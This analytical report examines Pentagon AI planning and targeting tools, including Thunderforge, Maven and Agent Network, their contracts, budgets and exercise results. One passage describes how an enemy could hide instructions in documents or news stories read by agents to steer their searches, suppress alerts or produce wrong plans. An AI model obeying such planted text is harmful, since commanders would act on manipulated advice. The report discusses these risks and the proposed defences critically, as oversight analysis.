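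Suppose planners at European Command want to move an armoured brigade to an ally's border within ten days. They enter the aim and the limits, and agents search databases for ships, ports, bridges and fuel. The planners may supply a draft plan, or an agent may write one. Agents with different specialities then examine the draft. A logistics agent might find that a bridge on the route cannot carry tanks, and another might find that the port has no air defences. The planners decide which objections to accept.

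Agents then turn the revised plan into inputs for the simulator and start a run. The simulator calculates when the brigade arrives and what it loses on the way. Agents extract the results, write a report and answer the planners' questions about it. Other agents can, on their own, start further runs with different assumptions, such as the enemy closing the port on day three. Scale says the system could work through thousands or even hundreds of thousands of variations before offering planners a structured set of options.

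Accounts differ in how much they emphasise drafting plans versus criticising them. The solicitation asked for draft plans and orders, but IEEE Spectrum described agents that criticise human plans and look for weaknesses the staff have missed. Scale's paper plays down paperwork, which it says language models already handle with ease, and concentrates on developing courses of action. Using agents to criticise plans is probably safer than using them to write plans, because an agent's draft sets the starting point for everyone who reviews it. If a critic raises a false objection, planners lose some time, and if it misses a flaw, they still have a plan that people wrote and understand.

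The simulator can catch some of the language model's worst mistakes. Bryce Goodman, who leads the project for the unit as a contractor, told IEEE Spectrum that a model might present a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia. A simulator that includes coastlines would reject that plan, but it could run another plan a hundred thousand times without detecting a false assumption that an ally will open its ports on the first day. That plan would then look far better tested than it was. Scale AI calls the resulting courses of action "validated", which can only mean that they were checked against what the simulator represents.

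The Pentagon now relies on specialist analysts to prepare the simulations' inputs and interpret their outputs. Scale wants planners to manage without them, which creates a further risk. A specialist might notice that an agent had entered a brigade's daily fuel use as its hourly use, but many planners wouldn't. Scale reasonably replies that modelling is often the first step staff abandon in a crisis because it takes too long. An imperfect simulation may be better than none, provided somebody can still inspect the inputs.

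Scale AI expects agents to cut the time needed to validate a course of action from weeks or months to hours or days. On a sales page, it promises that decisions that took days will be made "in minutes". The slower estimate is more believable for a theater plan, but the company gives no measurements to support either. Indo-Pacific Command tried some of the tools during its Pacific Sentry exercise in June 2025.

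### Theater planning and individual targets

The unit named three tasks for the first version: developing campaigns, allocating resources across a theater and making strategic assessments. A campaign is a series of operations meant to achieve a larger aim. Allocating resources means deciding how many aircraft, ships and munitions each part of the theater receives, and when. Strategic assessment means judging whether the whole effort is achieving its aim, which is much broader than assessing the damage from one strike.

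None of this requires anyone to choose an individual target. A theater plan may call for the enemy's armoured units to run short of fuel by the fifth day without naming a depot. To attack a particular depot, the staff must still establish where it is, whether it is a lawful target and whom the attack might harm. A bad theater plan can affect hundreds of later decisions, while a mistake about one target may affect only one strike. But many people review a theater plan, often over months, and there may be no time to correct a mistake about a target.

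A plan shapes later targeting through its priorities and the weapons it leaves available. If it sends most precision weapons to another part of the theater, the staff may have only weapons that would do more damage to a clinic next to the target. Scale AI describes SAFE-SiM as assessing mission effectiveness, logistics and the mix of forces, and does not mention expected harm to civilians. Unless planners also consider that harm, the option with the best chance of success could be the one that harms civilians most.

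### Scale's case for "agentic warfare"

Scale's paper argues that as rivals' weapons catch up with American ones, US forces need to gain their advantage by deciding faster. Scale says human staffs cannot absorb all the available data, so AI agents should make the first attempt at interpreting events and proposing responses. People would set the aims, judge the proposals and take responsibility for the risk. Scale thinks the main obstacles are now cultural and organisational. It wants the Pentagon to turn prototypes such as Thunderforge into permanently funded programmes, with support from the White House and Congress.

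Scale would profit from this advice, and some of the outside support for it is not fully independent. *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?* (Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer, 2025) contains an earlier version of the argument. Dan Tadross heads Scale's public-sector business, and Benjamin Jensen directs the Futures Lab at CSIS, which Scale thanks as a research partner in its paper.

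Scale AI overstates part of its case. It says theater planning can take two years and produces binders that are soon out of date, but it also acknowledges that US forces have a faster procedure for unexpected crises, which draws on existing concepts. The two-year figure applies to large plans prepared in advance, so it is a poor measure of how long the United States would need to respond to an attack. Scale argues more convincingly that an old plan may fit the crisis badly and that staff have little time to test a new one.

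The paper has no measured results for Thunderforge. Its one detailed example of testing is a 2020 pilot in which the Pentagon used computer vision to guard the perimeters of its sites. The models spotted intruders at least as well as people in bright daylight and full darkness, but did much worse at dawn and dusk. The testers therefore recommended halving the guard force in good conditions and restoring it to full strength in poor ones. This is a sensible way to field an imperfect system, but it is much harder to do for a planning agent, because testers can check whether an intruder was there but have no correct answer to compare a campaign plan with. Scale recommends comparing planning staffs that use agents with staffs that don't, which would be a much better test than a demonstration.

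Scale's examples go beyond planning. Its second main product idea, Agentic Alerting, uses agents to monitor sensors and decide which signals deserve attention. In one example, a ground sensor detects a vibration, and an agent sends the coordinates to a coordinating agent, which points a camera or a drone at the spot. If the sensors find a moving target, agents predict its path and aim cameras further along it, so that the network "hunts" for the target. These are the find, fix and track steps of dynamic targeting. The agents also execute their decisions, moving real sensors without waiting for someone to approve each step.

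The paper's more ambitious predictions include agents assembling air tasking orders, which assign missions to aircraft, and a single operator directing dozens of surveillance and strike drones with their help. Scale expects that attacks on individual targets will probably still need a direct human decision. But by the time a person makes that decision, agents could already have chosen where to point the sensors, which alerts to send the commander and which responses to offer.

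Alerting and planning are separate capabilities, but Scale AI says they share a technical foundation and would work best together. An alert could start the search for a response, with some agents running simulations while others track the threat. Scale was still developing both capabilities in January 2026. In a later discussion draft for NATO, it described its agentic systems as "piloted today" by the Department of War.

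Scale describes how an enemy might attack such systems. One method is to hide instructions in a document or web page that an agent will read. Language models do not reliably distinguish information from commands, so the hidden text could steer the agent's searches and recommendations. Donovan is connected to world news, so an enemy could attempt this by publishing a news story. Scale also warns that a manipulated agent could suppress alerts or produce plausible but wrong courses of action that people approve under pressure. Its proposed defences include narrow permissions, checks on where data came from, and ways for commanders to keep working when they no longer trust the agents.

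### Place in planning and targeting

The table shows where the published functions fit in the joint planning process and the targeting cycle. The entries for Agentic Alerting describe Scale's design, which is not part of Thunderforge.

| Function | Product | Planning step | Place in targeting | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and summarise documents | Donovan | Mission analysis | Phases 1 and 2 | Informs |
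| Extract locations from intelligence text | Donovan | Mission analysis | Phase 2, if the locations are possible targets | Informs |
| Draft or criticise courses of action | Thunderforge | Course-of-action development | Influences phase 1 | Recommends |
| Run and compare simulations | Thunderforge | Wargaming and comparison | Influences phase 1 | Recommends; executes only inside the simulator |
| Propose how to divide forces and munitions across a theater | Thunderforge | Course-of-action development and comparison | Limits the choices in phases 3 and 4 | Recommends |
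| Prioritise alerts | Agentic Alerting | None | Find and fix | Informs |
| Redirect sensors and follow a moving object | Agentic Alerting | None | Find, fix and track | Executes |

Donovan's role is the least fixed, because its users can build their own agents and connect them to existing systems. An intelligence section could use it to summarise foreign newspapers while another section used it to fill target folders.

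## Contracts, budgets and official announcements

Government records are a better guide than company pages to how far these platforms have spread, because officials usually have to give a sum, a date or the name of an organisation. Most of these records concern Maven, and they contain little on Thunderforge beyond the prototype award. Contracts and user accounts show only who has access, not whether a user queried a language model, looked at a map or never logged in.

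### Maven's contracts

In May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir a five-year contract for Maven worth up to $480 million. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that Palantir had previously been testing a prototype with a limited number of operators. The contract extended access to thousands of users in the Joint Staff and five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or in a field such as transport.

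The $480 million was a ceiling: under this type of contract, the government orders work as needed and may never reach the limit. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, saying it expected more demand. According to CSIS, the Pentagon added work on the Maven Smart System to that contract only in the fall of 2025. Some of the $1.3 billion may therefore have been for other parts of Maven, such as target recognition, although press reports usually treat it as money for the Maven Smart System.

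### The program-of-record memo

On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) explains that a program of record has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the outlet that this status is as permanent as a Pentagon program can get.

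Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, saw the new status mainly as a signal to the armed services to organise training and maintenance, which Maven had lacked. She also said Maven had grown rapidly because it had "very little structure", and worried that the change might stifle it. The training seems worth some loss of speed, since many of the new users will never have searched a military database.

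The memo also gave the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency 30 days to hand oversight of the platform to the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), on Feinberg's orders. Since 2022, CDAO had paid for Maven's licences and managed its text-based functions, while the agency handled imagery and built the computer-vision models. Future contracts would go through the Army's existing agreement with Palantir. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports almost two dozen such tasks.

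Feinberg told the office of Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, to take over the authority to approve Maven's security from the geospatial agency. Michael was already in charge of CDAO under an August 2025 order, described in Potomac Officers Club's *Pentagon’s AI Transition Puts Emil Michael on 120-Day Clock*. The same part of the Pentagon is therefore responsible both for expanding Maven's use and for deciding whether it is secure enough to run. This arrangement may provide the "clear lines of accountability" Feinberg promised, but it also takes the decision away from an outside agency that could have refused approval.

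A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the important thing to watch was whether Maven would remain a way of sharing information or become a command-and-control platform, with staff "doing targeting off of it". Stanley's demonstration that same month, in which a user ordered a strike from inside Maven, suggests that the software could already be used for command and control.

It is unclear whether the transition finished on time, as the Pentagon does not appear to have announced that Maven met the September deadline. In August, less than two months before the deadline, a Pentagon official said the department was still evaluating "programmatic options", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). By October a Super Intelligence Office, apparently CDAO under a new name, was supporting Maven, according to Soldier Systems Daily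 (2026).

### The fiscal 2027 request

The Pentagon pays for Maven largely through a budget program called Mission Command Applications. It planned to spend more than $103 million on it in fiscal 2025 and more than $240 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for more than $2 billion, and it plans to request over $1.9 billion for each of the following four years. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026), over $1.5 billion of the 2027 request would widen access to Maven. Another $60 million would pay for a browser-based command centre for troops with poor connections.

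The Pentagon's budget material also gives a combined figure of $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, another battle-management platform. The two totals probably overlap, so adding them would count much of the money twice.

Maven's budget pays for licences, engineers who connect new data sources and turn staff procedures into software, other companies' applications, and cloud computing. The published description has no separate item for language models, and some of their cost may be budgeted elsewhere, so Maven's budget is a poor guide to how much the Pentagon spends on them for planning and targeting. *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists the $2.3 billion as part of a $58.5 billion request for AI and command and control. That request also includes $6.8 billion for putting AI into military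 systems and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure.

Not all of Palantir's Pentagon income comes from Maven. In August 2026 Feinberg told officials to find up to $243.9 million for Palantir services through March 2027. *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in the one-page memo he praised the company's help with delays in munitions production but did not specify which products the money would buy.

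Official descriptions of Maven's purpose vary. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* describes Maven as providing "AI-enabled decision-making systems" for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's long-running plan to link the sensors, weapons and decision-makers of all the services and their allies. On its website, CDAO calls Maven a tactical platform that combines sensor data to detect objects, which sounds much more like the original drone-video project. Neither description mentions language models.

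In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, criticised the wider command-and-control plan, though not Maven specifically. According to CSIS, it found that the Pentagon had no framework for guiding the work and had not set concrete goals or tracked progress towards them. It also found that the services were duplicating each other's efforts, restrictive rules hampered the use of data, and few people knew the lessons of earlier experiments. Feinberg has since ordered a new plan for managing the whole effort. The 2027 request is about twenty times the 2025 figure, and without agreed measures of progress, Congress would find it hard to tell whether the extra money had improved decisions.

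### Who has Maven

Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes figures from James Mazol, Michael's deputy, of about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. Mazol linked the latest increase to the war with Iran.

By these figures, the number of users doubled about every six months from May 2025 to January 2026, which is the rate Palantir claims for the past two years or more. The next doubling took about eight months. Palantir's claimed rate is harder to reconcile with its own testimony in 2024, when its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told a congressional committee that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users, according to a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today, *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026). Counting back from 20,000 at the claimed rate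 gives only about 10,000 users in late 2024. Palantir and the Pentagon may have counted users differently, and neither has published a definition of a user.

The 2024 Maven contract covered five combatant commands, and by March 2026 every combatant command used the platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). A Pentagon official would not tell DefenseScoop in August whether all of them had the latest tools. A command that "uses Maven" may run its whole operations centre on it or have only a few analysts with accounts.

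In August 2025 the Marine Corps gave dozens of units access to Maven, but only on the Pentagon's secret-level network. A licence that took effect on October 1, 2026 opened it to every Marine command and organisation, including the reserves, on any network their people are cleared to use. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) also reports that some 5,500 Marines used the system in the month before an August training summit. Some of that use is routine paperwork, such as situation reports, which Marines now file through a Maven application instead of by hand.

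NATO bought its own version of the platform in 2025, and Colonel David's task force has been building applications on it. Stanley said at the September conference covered by Defense One that the Pentagon was also working with Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and "a few" NATO and Asian allies to understand their needs.

As Maven expands, its user count becomes a worse measure of how much it is used for targeting. Stanley said the Pentagon was extending Maven to logistics, readiness, supply chains and budgets, partly because the Iran war had shown the need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. Many of the 100,000 users may therefore be tracking stocks of missiles or spare parts. That work can still affect which targets a force is able to attack, but it is much further removed from the decision to strike.

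One official figure comes closer to measuring work with language. According to Terrill, officials say Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day for intelligence and operations. A language model could be summarising those pages, but older software could instead be indexing them or searching for keywords, so the figure shows little about what the model does.

### Agent Network

The Pentagon wants Agent Network to start work itself, whereas in the uses of Maven described so far, a person usually opens the software and asks for something. The Pentagon announced the project on June 25, 2026, as the second of seven "pace-setting projects" in its AI strategy. CDAO leads it with Pacific Command, Southern Command and European Command. Central Command, which was fighting the war with Iran, is not among the named partners.

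Agent Network builds on Palantir's command-and-control software and on technology from Lumbra, an AI-coordination software company led by military veterans and intelligence professionals. In May, Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) had already described the project's aim as embedding agents in command systems such as Maven. It is therefore better understood as an addition to these systems than as a rival.

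According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The department lists targeting among the agents' purposes but says they do not select or strike targets on their own. MeriTalk also lists "predictive targeting" but does not define it. The phrase could mean predicting where a known missile launcher will drive next or which building the enemy will use for storage. The second is much riskier because the agent would be proposing a new target based on an inference.

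An analyst who asks an agent whether any recent reports mention launchers near a certain town can notice if the answer doesn't fit the question. If the search finds nothing, the analyst still knows that it was done. With continuous scanning, someone writes a standing instruction in advance, such as watching for signs of launchers moving, and the agent selects which of the day's reports match it. The staff see only what the agent flags, so if it misreads the one report that matters, they get no alert and have no reason to check.

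False alarms are a problem too, because important events are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents read 100,000 reports a day, ten of which describe a launcher that is really moving. An agent that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest would produce about 100 false alerts a day, so only about one alert in twelve would be real. Staff might start dismissing alerts without reading them, or the agent's builder might make it more selective, which would cause it to miss more launchers. The Pentagon would need the real numbers to know whether the system helped, and it has published none.

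The case for scanning is that people cannot read everything either. An agent could connect a fuel delivery in one report with a road closure in another when no analyst would have thought to compare them. If it only passed the two reports to an analyst, a mistake would mostly waste time. The Pentagon wants agents to go further and present options, a term it doesn't define. An option might be to send a drone for another look, move a ship out of range or attack. When a proposed attack appears within seconds, staff still have to validate the target and estimate the harm to civilians, so these checks will look like the cause of any delay.

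An alert can also change how people treat the evidence. An analyst who builds a case from separate reports learns where it is weak, but a commander who receives a finished option has to work backwards through the original reports to find its weak points, and needs access to them to do so.

The department promises testing and oversight throughout development and fielding. Robert Malpass, a deputy chief at CDAO, said in April that its testers were working on how to evaluate the safety and reliability of workflows that use AI, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network*. This suggests CDAO was still developing its evaluation methods two months before the launch.

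Keeping track of the agents may be harder than testing any one of them. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports that offices across the department were enthusiastically building their own agents. An intelligence security official who does not work directly on Agent Network acknowledged that following how each one performs is a major challenge, and the article concludes that governing them all "will be nearly impossible". This is believable given that staff created more than 100,000 agents in five weeks on GenAI.mil, the department's general portal for AI tools, according to an unnamed Pentagon source cited by Potomac Officers Club.

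Most of those agents probably have nothing to do with targeting, and three commands working with a few contractors should be able to keep their own list. The harder problem is that one agent's mistakes can pass to another. If a homemade agent summarises reports and saves the summaries in a database that Agent Network scans, its mistakes can reach a commander as part of an option, even if the people in charge of Agent Network do not know the homemade agent exists.

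Defense One also cites a more theoretical objection from Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the technology company Infosys. Sikka argues that a language model performs a limited number of operations for each piece of text it produces, so it must fail at tasks that need more computation. This objection is weak against agents, which can work through a problem at length and pass calculations to other software. Illia Pashkov, a software founder quoted in the same article, has seen such systems do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. Pashkov has a more practical worry, that a confident agent will run without limits, a log or a person responsible for its decisions.

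The Pentagon described nearly all of Agent Network's effects in the future tense, and as of early December 2026 there appears to be no public report of any of the three commands using it. In the closest report, *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, Vincent (2026) writes that technical specialists working beside the staff of another headquarters, Transportation Command, built dozens of prototype applications during the Iran war, some of them AI bots. Nothing published connects these applications with Agent Network, and Transportation Command moves troops and supplies for the other commands.

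## Exercises and field trials

An exercise can show whether the software improves a staff's work, which contracts and user counts cannot. To do so, it needs one staff to do a task with the software, another to do the same task without it, and someone to score both results. Few published trials come close to this. Most accounts come from the military services that ran the trials or the companies that supplied the tools, and they give far more detail on speed than on mistakes.

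### Scarlet Dragon

The most quoted result for Maven comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began in 2020. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported that the corps used Maven to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war. The corps's cell had roughly 20 people, whereas the Iraq cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

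Soldiers in these exercises practise the whole targeting sequence, from finding possible targets to firing at them. They start with simulations and work up to live rounds against practice targets.

Probasco doesn't define "match". It could mean the number of targets per day, the minutes from detection to approval, the share of targets hit or the opinion of experienced officers. The study has no figure for either cell. It was about how the Army developed Maven, and Probasco considered details of the working system unsuitable for publication. The evidence came from a visit to one development exercise in June 2023 and interviews through February 2024, many with people who had helped build the system.

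The hundredfold difference overstates the saving in staff, partly because the two headcounts seem to cover different things. The 2,000 apparently includes everyone who supported the Iraq cell, while the 20 are only the members of the corps's own cell. The 20 may leave out the company engineers who worked beside the soldiers during the exercises, teaching them the software and collecting complaints. The Iraq cell also had to deal with a real enemy.

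A large saving is still plausible because the old process was laborious. Without Maven, the Army staff who coordinate artillery and air strikes had no easy access to satellite images. Maven gave them the images and replaced much of the manual handling of requests.

Little or none of this was due to language models. The AI that Probasco describes is computer vision, and the rest is workflow software and connections between data sources. At a conference in August 2024, the corps's General John Cogbill likewise described machine learning that identifies possible targets and software that passes them to a shooter, according to MeriTalk (2024). Palantir announced its partnership with Anthropic three months later, so the exercises cannot have used Claude through that partnership. Some users may have had an older language model, but neither Probasco nor Cogbill credits one.

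Scarlet Dragon is also a good example of people controlling an algorithm. Soldiers noticed that a detection model performed worse as the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. In other cases they switched off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped. They could do this because they could see on the screen when a model had drawn a box around the wrong object, whereas a summary doesn't show what it has left out.

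Army leaders now hope that firing units can use Maven to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour about whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Later rounds of the exercise have tested new equipment but have not produced a public measure of decision quality. In Scarlet Dragon 26-1, for example, a unit loaded a rocket launcher onto a transport aircraft while receiving targeting data through Maven, according to the U.S. Department of War. This does not establish whether the targets were correct.

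### Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry

In Pacific Sentry, Indo-Pacific Command's annual exercise, headquarters staff and subordinate commands face a simulated enemy. The command held the first part in April 2025. Before the second part, Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, said staff would combine their existing reasoning models with Thunderforge's agents and simulations, and use the agents to assess courses of action (Defense One, *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, 2025).

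Neither the command nor Scale AI appears to have published any results. The exercise's main purposes include training staff and certifying subordinate commands as ready for combat, and it was not designed to test software. The two parts might have allowed a rough comparison of the same staff with and without Thunderforge, but the practice they gained between the parts could also explain any difference. Pacific Sentry therefore provides good evidence that military planners tried the agents but none that their plans improved.

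Any unpublished measurements may also be out of date. In March 2026 Stephenson said the command was moving faster towards "model-neutral" tools after the government banned Anthropic's products, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it's working to adjust* (2026). The model that Thunderforge's agents used in the exercise is not public. A command that replaces a model needs to repeat its tests, because the new one may fail on different tasks.

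### The 36 percent claim

In the fall of 2026, Scale AI began advertising that, in independent testing by "a leading defense research organization", planning teams completed mission analysis 36 percent faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups. This wording comes from *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest that summarised a Breaking Defense item on a Scale e-book. The public accounts omit the organisation's name, the number and experience of the teams, their tasks and the method of scoring quality. It is also unclear whether the teams used Thunderforge or another Scale product.

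The phrase "36 percent faster" is also ambiguous. A ten-hour analysis would take 6.4 hours if the teams needed 36 percent less time, or about 7.4 hours if they worked at 1.36 times the normal speed.

Scale AI's advertisement, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, then applies the figure to all "strategic and operational planning time". Mission analysis is only one of seven steps in joint planning. If it takes a fifth of the total time, cutting it by 36 percent shortens the whole process by about 7 percent. Thunderforge's main purpose is to help develop and simulate courses of action, later steps that the reported result doesn't cover.

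The claim about quality is hard to check. Mission analysis includes separating facts from assumptions, identifying risks and restating the mission in one sentence. *MA-Bench* (2026), a paper on testing language models at this work, points out that there is no single correct answer. Two good briefs can differ in wording and emphasis, and a confident error can do more damage than an omission. Suppose one brief omits a port's capacity and another wrongly states that the port can handle tanks. A grader who counts completed items would score the second brief higher, although acting on it could send a brigade to the wrong place.

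A saving of this size is plausible for work that consists largely of reading and writing. But in June 2026 Scale AI wrote in *Agentic Warfare—Wargaming & Experimentation* that there was still "too little comparative evidence" on AI in wargaming and planning, and that senior leaders lacked credible proof of which tools improve the speed of planning or the quality of courses of action. Scale has not published its own test, so leaders still lack that proof.

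### A staff-college experiment with Palantir agents

*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) gives a much fuller public account of a smaller experiment on the same kind of work. The experiment compared two groups at the US Army Command and General Staff College. Fourteen students did a mission analysis in the usual way, with minimal help from AI. Two others built agents on Palantir's Vantage platform and used them to analyse the same scenario.

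One agent read all the scenario documents and doctrine, and listed tasks, constraints, assumptions and shortages. A second studied the enemy and the terrain. A third combined their work into a timeline, a problem statement and a mission statement, and a fourth turned the results into slides. The large group took about five hours, or about 70 person-hours in total. The pair took about two hours, or 4 person-hours, and spent half of that time setting up the agents.

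Weist and Kepley rated the agents' brief as 60 percent equivalent to the human one, or 90 percent without the slides that depended on visuals. The section on enemy and terrain scored only 30 percent, because the agent could only describe maps, not draw them. The agents' mission and problem statements were clearer than the students', but their brief lacked some elements, such as risk assessments, which Weist and Kepley traced to gaps in the agents' instructions.

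A score of 100 percent meant an exact match with the students' work, so an agent that caught something the students had missed would gain nothing and might even lose marks. The experiment consisted of one run, and the paper mentions no independent graders. The agents used models equivalent to GPT-4.1, which were old by late 2026, so newer ones might well do better. The experiment is good evidence that two people with agents can draft most of the text of a mission analysis very quickly, but weak evidence on whether a commander should trust the draft.

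### The Air Force's planning experiments

The Air Force ran three experiments in 2025 called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Developers had about two weeks to build prototypes to help the officers and airmen who direct air battles. In its reports on the second and third experiments, the Air Force did not identify the companies or specify which tools used language models, so the results are evidence about AI planning aids in general rather than about Maven or Thunderforge.

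The Air Force claimed that AI made planning seven times faster in the first experiment without adding mistakes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The second experiment compared people working alone with people using the tools at matching weapons and aircraft to targets, a task in phases three and four of the targeting cycle. Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the project, said that people produced three options in about 16 minutes, while a tool produced ten in roughly eight seconds.

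*Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025), the Air Force's own account, describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" but doesn't give the human score. In one case, 70 percent of a tool's recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent.

General Claude was more cautious and said that the options weren't always viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor that the software had chosen without allowing for cloud. This sort of error is easy to miss because the weapon suits the target and is a bad choice only because of the weather.

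The volume of output makes checking harder. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At one minute each, a person would need five hours to check the options for a single target. In practice the software would have to rank the options and the person would look at the first few, so the ranking would matter more than the total. The eight-second figure covers only the time needed to generate options, not the time a person needs to find the bad ones.

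The third experiment, in September 2025, had the strongest results. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems that included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting ship. People working without the tools took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid (Henley 2026, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*). The best tool scored 97 percent, but the Air Force's organisers published no scores for the others. The software was up to 90 percent faster than people working without it, and the organisers saw no hallucinations.

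Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) why the comparison put the human planners at a disadvantage. The organisers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The networks and data were unclassified substitutes for those the operators knew. Both sides received about 20 pages of background, which the best software retained but people forgot under pressure.

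The developers of the winning tool had also standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and converted the written guidance into a form the software could use. The gap between 48 and 97 percent therefore partly reflects how well each side absorbed new material, which this preparation made easier for the side using the tool. The gap would probably be smaller with experienced planners on their usual systems.

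Another reason for caution is that the simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. The general's example of a bad option in the second experiment involved cloud, so the 97 percent score doesn't establish that developers had solved that problem. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the project's framework. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, which is probably a fair summary of the tools.

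### Transportation Command's applications

Transportation Command's specialists built about 33 applications in the first two weeks of the Iran war, the command's chief data and AI officer, Ryan Samuelson, told Vincent. They worked under real conditions, not in a trial. Leaders had moved them onto the operations floor, where staff brought them problems, and Samuelson asked for a first working version within 24 hours. The team built and connected everything in Maven.

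One tool read incoming State Department cables and summarised those likely to affect transport, such as cables about restrictions on bases or overflight. Another took about 15 seconds to summarise the past day's movements for the commander, including how many were late. Samuelson said four or five people had previously needed hours to do this.

The two tools carry different risks. Ordinary software can count late aircraft from a database, and staff can check the total. The model has to select what matters from the cables. If it leaves out a new overflight ban, planners may send an aircraft along a closed route. Samuelson's account includes no error rate for either tool, and a 24-hour deadline leaves little time to measure one.

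Some of the prototypes were still in use months later, which suggests that staff found them helpful. The applications described did reading, counting and summarising, and none of them chose a target. They are among the clearest public examples of what AI tools did inside Maven during a war.

### Ten times faster, then five times faster

An anonymous National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency official cited by CSIS claimed that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and language models make it a further five times faster, which would be a fiftyfold gain overall. The agency built Maven's computer-vision models, so it had an interest in a large number, but the bigger problem is that "targeting" could mean one task or the whole process.

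Suppose, with invented figures, that processing a target takes 100 minutes: 40 to search images, 30 to read and write reports, and 30 to validate the target, estimate collateral damage and obtain approval. If computer vision makes the search ten times faster, it takes 4 minutes. If language models make the reading and writing five times faster, they take 6. The remaining steps still take 30 minutes, so the total falls to 40 minutes, only two and a half times faster than before.

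For the whole process to be 50 times faster, it would have to take only two minutes, including the legal and collateral-damage checks. The official may instead have meant the speed of particular tasks, or the number of possible targets a staff can process in a day. Either is more believable, but 50 times as many possible targets would give the people who validate them 50 times as much to check.

In late 2026, Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, said that automated target recognition had "really earned its place", according to Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*. He said that AI could speed up research and searches, but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today". His assessment is an opinion rather than a measurement, but it supports the larger role for computer vision and fits the published trials,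 where the gains come from finding objects, retrieving information and drafting text.

### Enemies, bad data and errors

A real enemy would try to make the software fail. Pacific Sentry had a simulated opponent, but there is no public sign that this opponent attacked Thunderforge's agents, such as by planting false reports. Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026) recommends testing agents across entire workflows with spoofed inputs, incomplete information and manipulated data.

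Source data can also be wrong without enemy action. In the third Air Force experiment, people and software worked from the same prepared briefing, and the best tool benefited from extra cleaning. Software that reliably retains the contents of a spreadsheet will also retain its errors. A harder trial would include an outdated no-strike list or two reports that place the same depot in different towns, and would record whether the agent or the staff detected the errors.

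Few error rates have been published, and those that exist combine very different mistakes. A 97 percent score means 30 bad options in every thousand, but it doesn't show whether those options would waste fuel or endanger a clinic. Ohlund's list of what the tools considered includes risk, fuel, time and routes, but not civilians. The military also lacks shared tests for comparing products. According to CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, only about 2 percent of AI benchmarks relate to defence, and the Pentagon has no active collection of benchmarks for military workflows.

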